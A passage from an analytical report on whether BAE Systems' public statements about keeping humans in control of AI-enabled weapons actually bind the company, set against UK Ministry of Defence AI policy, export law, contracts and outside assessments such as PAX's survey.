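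The ministry was more candid about suppliers. It praised some, without naming them, for an "exceptionally conscientious" approach, but also found that suppliers' abilities varied and that its own organisations needed more consistent contract terms. It encouraged the senior officers to develop terms that reflect its expectations. A year after JSP 936, the ministry's demands on BAE could therefore still depend on which of its organisations was buying.

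### Criticism and the government's replies

The campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained papers from the advisory panel under freedom of information law. In *Military AI: MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023), the group complained that the guidelines needed to put the 2022 policy into practice were still in draft, and that the ministry refused to publish the panel's minutes and terms of membership. Panel members had also pressed for openness. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) show that they again urged the ministry in January 2024 to publish as much as it could.

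The Ministry of Defence now publishes the panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes, which largely meets the complaint about secrecy. It answered the complaint about missing guidelines with JSP 936, but issued that document more than two years after the principles.

In December 2023, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons found that the ministry's practice had not lived up to its "ambitious, safe and responsible" slogan, and asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. Enemark had told the committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that Britain's existing definition, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent", would seem to cover only very sophisticated future AI. A broader definition, like that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, would include some existing weapons.

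The government replied in February 2024 that it would not adopt a new definition, and that existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee. This does not address Enemark's point. Although the law of war applies to every weapon, whatever its label, a promise not to build autonomous weapons restricts little if hardly any weapons meet the definition.

### Where policy stands in late 2026

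The 2022 policy probably still stands, although officials told the advisory panel in December 2025 that they wanted to update the ministry's approach to AI because the technology and the threats had changed. They saw the update as a chance to reaffirm the ethical principles and strengthen the policy on responsible AI. JSP 936 remained in use in 2026, when Hogan Lovells described it as the main framework for responsible military AI in Britain. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

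Drone Wars UK reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry has replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. It also reports that the ministry gave £100 million to a new taskforce for rapid AI development, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It does not say whether those exemptions extend to JSP 936. If they do, the fastest-moving projects could have the fewest ethical checks.

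Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the government's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, signed a deal in August that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States in September. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry uses AI. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, but it leaves room for adaptation, which is a reason to ask for a firmer requirement.

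The government still describes its aims much as it did in 2022. In a written answer of 20 October (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026), Uma Kumaran said for the Foreign Office that Britain promotes "safe, legal and ethical" military AI through the United Nations, NATO and other international talks. Her answer, to a question about international cooperation, did not mention human control.

Overton warned in *Britain's military AI revolution* (October 2026) that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. In *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026), Overton also criticised the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure undermines the fourth principle, because the ministry can hardly show that it is reducing harm it doesn't record.

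The standard for weapons could also loosen. Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that Al Carns, as armed forces minister, suggested in 2026 that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions. The ministry had begun reviewing its rules on autonomous systems that February. Carns may have meant a case like the ship's, which the 2022 policy already allows. If he meant attacks on people without even preset limits, the government would have to abandon its current standard to allow them, and BAE would have to choose between Short's sentence and its main British customer's orders.

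## How far the statements bind, and what outsiders have found

Short's sentence could stop BAE from accepting such an order only if it binds the company. The claim that BAE's public statements constrain what it builds rests on four premises:

1. The statement is specific enough that BAE could break it.
2. Someone in the company has a duty to follow it.
3. Outsiders can detect a breach.
4. A breach has a cost.

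A government or shareholder with only BAE's word can't tell a sincere promise from a convenient one, so detection and cost matter to anyone outside the company. BAE's engineers may still sincerely want a human in the loop, and people do keep promises that nobody can check. Short's sentence is the most promising statement to test, but the "AI with purpose" page is more typical of what BAE publishes.

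### Whether BAE could break the statements

Short's sentence clearly forbids BAE from building at least one thing, a drone that picks out people and kills them without anyone approving any step. No reading of "key decisions" would excuse such a drone, because the sentence names lethal force.

Existing weapons are harder to judge. MBDA, the missile maker that BAE part-owns, produces a guided missile called Dual-Mode Brimstone. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes a description of the missile from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to the institute, the user assigns the missile an area to search for targets of a predefined type, and it has no human-in-the-loop mode after launch. In this use, the pilot decides to launch, but the missile selects which vehicle to hit. Brimstone complies with Short's sentence if the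 launch is the key decision. If the key decision is the choice of vehicle, BAE already part-owned the maker of a non-compliant weapon when Short wrote the sentence.

Enemark argued that giving AI more of a weapon's functions might reduce human control to an unacceptable level, even if people still performed some of them. If successive versions of an armed boat took over the search, then the identification and then the aiming, until the operator only had to press a button, it would be hard to say which version broke Short's rule.

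Most of the promises on BAE Systems' "AI with purpose" page are too vague to break. The company promises AI "with responsibility at its core", and it is hard to imagine an event that would prove this false. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, calls "responsible AI" an "elastic moniker" that risks hollowing out ethical thinking about war. The page's promise that "every model is traceable, monitored, and compliant" is firmer, because a single unmonitored model would make it false. But that promise is about keeping track of software and doesn't address who decides to fire.

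### Who has to follow them

"Our position" in Short's article almost certainly meant BAE's position, and he didn't invent it. BAE used almost the same words in a 2018 letter to Facing Finance, a German civil society organisation. In the letter, which Slijper quotes, BAE also wrote that humans "must always be in charge" of decisions such as the use of lethal force. Roger Carr, BAE's chairman at the time of the PAX report, had called autonomous weapons "very dangerous" and "fundamentally wrong".

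BAE has not always used such strong wording. When PAX surveyed arms companies in 2019, BAE answered that it supported its customers' view that "there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper pointed out that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control". For example, giving a Brimstone its search area counts as input. BAE's answer also depended on its customers' view, which they can change. A year later Short went back to the stronger wording. These shifts would be consistent with having no internal rule that fixed the company's position, but they could also just reflect different people answering different letters.

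QinetiQ, another British defence company, gave PAX a much better answer. Its ethics committee had developed a group-wide policy on unmanned systems, which its main board approved. The policy prohibited developing any system "capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". An engineer asked to build such a weapon could cite that policy at QinetiQ, but at BAE could cite only Short's article, which a manager could dismiss as just an article.

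BAE already has rules that could be used to impose such a ban. In a corporate responsibility document, it commits to making products that meet "the ethical standards of the business". If BAE declared that keeping a human in the loop was one of those standards, Short's statement would become a requirement for every weapon it makes.

BAE Systems' *Product Trading Policy* (2026) may also bind the company. According to the public summary, dated 21 July, the policy requires the company to evaluate the "responsible trading risks" of any product, which would include an autonomous weapon, and to report on relevant matters in regular business reviews. But BAE does not mention AI in the summary or say which risks would stop a sale.

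The "AI with purpose" page binds the company even less, because if it became inaccurate, employees could comply with the Code of Conduct by rewriting the page instead of changing the product.

### Whether outsiders would notice a breach

The difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a small change in software. If BAE removed the authorisation step from the P38, the boat and its gun would look the same to outsiders. The customer would probably know about the change, but might have asked for it.

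Taranis, an experimental combat drone developed by a team that BAE led, shows how little an observer could learn from a test flight. Slijper writes that Taranis would fly to a preselected area, identify and target a threat, and send data home for a human operator to verify before approving an attack. That design fits Short's sentence, but *The Times* reported in 2016 that BAE was "proceeding on the basis that an autonomous strike capability could be required". A drone that can already find and target a threat may need few visible changes to attack it without approval.

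PAX had the same difficulty. Slijper relied on public information and the survey, and drew no conclusions about how much autonomy or human control the products had. He also noticed that arms companies used to advertise autonomy, and that many began to mention a "human in the loop" after autonomous weapons became controversial, so the phrase in a brochure is weak evidence about a weapon's design.

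Employees are the people most likely to reveal a breach. BAE Systems runs an ethics helpline that accepts anonymous reports from staff and outsiders. Reports go to the company's own Ethics Officers, who keep investigations confidential, so the company could correct a breach without the public hearing of it. Similarly, a customer could check the promise of traceable models by asking to see a model's records, but an ordinary reader of the web page couldn't.

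### What a breach would cost

BAE has paid a large fine before over a false assurance about its ethics. In 2000, when it wanted to expand in America, the company promised the US government that it would comply with American anti-bribery law, according to City AM's *BAE pleads guilty and pays fine*. SEC Actions' *BAE Systems Pleads Guilty to FCPA Violations*, citing the court papers, reports that BAE falsely said it would create policies and procedures to ensure this. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included making false statements about its compliance programme and violating arms export laws, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million*. BAE also accepted an independent compliance monitor for three years, according to The Maritime Executive's *BAE Ordered to Pay Criminal Fine of $400 Million* (2010).

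The fine also covered the export offences, so it doesn't show the penalty for the false assurance alone. The important difference from Short's sentence is that BAE gave the 2000 assurance to a government that could investigate and prosecute the company, while Short was addressing visitors to a website. If BAE gave a government Short's sentence as a formal undertaking, breaking it could be very expensive.

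There is no public sign that BAE has faced consequences over a statement on AI, but nobody has shown that it broke one.

### Whether law and contracts do the binding instead

BAE's best defence is that other rules already bind it, so its web pages don't need to. The company made a version of this argument when critics linked its products to war crimes. In *BAE Systems responds to allegations linking its products to war crimes*, Matheson (2018) answered on BAE's behalf that the company's activities were subject to international trade controls and its own trading principles.

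BAE Systems' *Lessons from the Defence industry* (2025), a paper on what cyber companies could learn from arms companies, calls regulation and its enforcement "the backbone of responsible behaviour". It draws on a literature review and anonymous interviews with people from industry, government and universities. BAE published the paper but says its views are not the position of any single organisation. It is still a useful guide to how people in the industry think voluntary standards and law fit together.

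Four kinds of rule are relevant to an armed AI-enabled system:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | What it leaves to BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | BAE and the customer | Whatever they agree, which can include human approval and testing | Whether to bid, and what to build with its own money |
| Export licence | BAE | The goods, the destination and the intended use | Whether to seek the sale |
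| Legal review of new weapons | The state | Whether international law would prohibit using the weapon | Whether to offer a lawful weapon |
| Safety regulation | BAE and the armed forces | Accidental harm | Whether a person must approve intended harm |

Contracts are the most powerful of these, because a customer can test for an approval step and reject a weapon that lacks one. But contracts, like the Code's rules on products, enforce only what the customer orders.

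The customer also has to understand what it is buying. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the ministry's assurance requirements "cannot be meaningfully applied" at the point of purchase without technically capable buyers. It cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry which found that AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions. If buyers can't judge a model, JSP 936 may in practice require little of suppliers beyond paperwork.

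Overton (2026), in *Did arms firms help shape MoD spending rules*, reports from government documents that BAE, Palantir and other defence firms influenced the ministry's procurement rules. This influence makes contracts a less independent check on BAE. It doesn't prove that BAE weakened any requirement on AI, and companies often know things about procurement that a ministry needs to hear.

Export licences bind BAE directly, and people who break the rules can go to prison. Interviewees for BAE Systems' cyber paper named export control as one of the biggest drivers of responsible behaviour. But according to the paper, British licences don't provide for monitoring how a buyer uses the product or approving later sales to third parties. If BAE exported an armed boat with an approval step and the buyer removed that step, licensing officials might never find out. Weapons that BAE sells to the British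 armed forces for use at home don't need an export licence.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states, rather than companies, to review new weapons. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States, BAE's biggest market, is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Governments do not have to publish the results. The law of war does not explicitly require a person to approve each shot, so a weapon could pass the review and still operate in a way that Short's sentence rules out.

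Together these rules probably control what BAE builds far more than its web pages do. But they don't replace Short's sentence, because none of them requires a human in the loop unless a customer asks for one. The sentence would matter if a customer ordered a lawful weapon that fires without approval. Schwarz notes that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical", and in this case the law would leave the decision to BAE.

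The cyber paper supports this view of voluntary standards, saying that company policies fill gaps in the law and that firms can update them faster than governments can update regulation. Ethics committees at defence companies may even reject a lawful sale. Some companies also scrutinise sales involving new capabilities or markets more closely, to manage the risk of misuse. BAE Systems does not identify these companies, so the paper doesn't show that BAE has ever turned down an autonomous weapon.

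The paper also lists what helps make responsible behaviour happen in practice, including clear accountability for decisions, duties written into company policies, mandatory training, criteria that product and sales teams can apply, and ways to report irresponsible behaviour. BAE's anti-corruption rules have most of these features, but as far as the public record shows, its AI statements have few. BAE's own list could be a starting point for turning Short's sentence into a working rule.

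### Reputation, investors and recruitment

Another defence of BAE's statements is that the company would suffer if people stopped believing them. BAE argues in the cyber paper that irresponsible use of a product can damage a defence company's reputation and share price, and that a reputation for ethical conduct helps it recruit and keep staff.

This is plausible, particularly for recruitment. Software engineers who can build autonomy for weapons can also find civilian jobs, and some would leave a company they thought had lied to them. But the paper gives no figures for staff or investors a defence company lost this way. It cites a survey in which 86% of consumers said authenticity mattered when they chose brands, which is poor evidence about a company that sells mainly to governments.

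The paper's best example is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone-hacking software, whose shares investors came to regard as "valueless". Public anger contributed, but the US government had also restricted the company's access to American technology, so it is hard to say how much harm a bad reputation alone would have done.

Investors can punish a company on ethical grounds, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund did when it excluded BAE in 2018 over nuclear weapons. But the fund objected to a kind of product, so its decision doesn't show that investors would punish BAE for breaking a promise about human control, and they would have to discover the breach first.

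Public opinion is also a weak check because it varies with how the question is worded. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) found considerable opposition in Britain and the United States to lethal autonomous systems. Opposition fell significantly when the question gave some context and did not frame the issue as a matter of life or death, or of humans being out of the loop. A company could therefore reduce the damage to its reputation by describing a weapon differently, without changing how it works. Those findings are five years old, and the researchers expected opinion to remain volatile.

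### What outside assessments examined

PAX's survey is the closest thing to an outside assessment of BAE's position on autonomous weapons. It covered 50 arms companies, chosen for their size or their work on relevant technology. PAX asked them whether they were developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons, and whether they had a policy on such weapons. Only 11 responded, and eight of those, including BAE, answered the questions. BAE said it was not developing or making lethal autonomous weapons or their key components.

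PAX then ranked the companies by whether they developed relevant technology, worked on increasingly autonomous weapons and had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. It rated four as "best practice", 16 as "medium concern" and 30 as "high concern". The four included QinetiQ but not BAE, whose position Slijper described as less clear. PAX's "medium concern" category included companies that worked on relevant technology but explained how they ensured human control, which fits BAE's reply.

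The ranking measured commitments and known areas of work, so it can't show whether any company kept its word. PAX co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wanted a ban, which may have influenced its judgements, but it quoted the companies' answers so that readers could judge for themselves. Its findings date from 2019, before Short's article and most of BAE's current products.

In October 2026, Action on Armed Violence, a British group that studies the harm weapons do, published an article by Overton on oversight of the British military's adoption of AI. Overton warned about reliance on private contractors but did not audit BAE's promises.

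The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International has assessed BAE's anti-bribery programme much more thoroughly. In 2020 it scored the programme on 51 questions, each worth up to two points. The assessors explained each score and quoted the published documents they had relied on, with page numbers. BAE could see where it lost points, and anyone who disagreed with a score could check the evidence.

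BAE scored 76 out of 102, placing it in band B. It got full marks for leadership and organisational culture and 11 out of 12 for internal controls, but only half marks for customer engagement and for offsets (side deals, such as local investment, that arms sellers offer to buyers' countries). The score is based on published documents, so it can't show whether employees follow the rules. BAE's offence in the American case was giving false assurances about its compliance programme, and an assessor who only read documents might have believed them.

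No organisation appears to have published a comparable assessment of BAE's AI commitments, but it isn't hard to see how one would begin. Transparency International's first four questions, on which BAE earned full marks for its anti-bribery programme, adapt easily to human control of weapons:

- **Has the company's leadership authorised a public commitment?** Partly. Carr's remarks and the 2018 letter come close, but BAE has no equivalent of the anti-corruption document that its chief executive introduced under his own name.
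- **Does a policy explicitly apply to all employees and directors?** BAE has published none.
- **Does the board or one of its committees oversee the commitment?** The whole board now discusses technology, but BAE does not say that the directors check whether its weapons keep a human in the loop.
- **Is a senior executive responsible, with a direct line to the board?** BAE has not named one.
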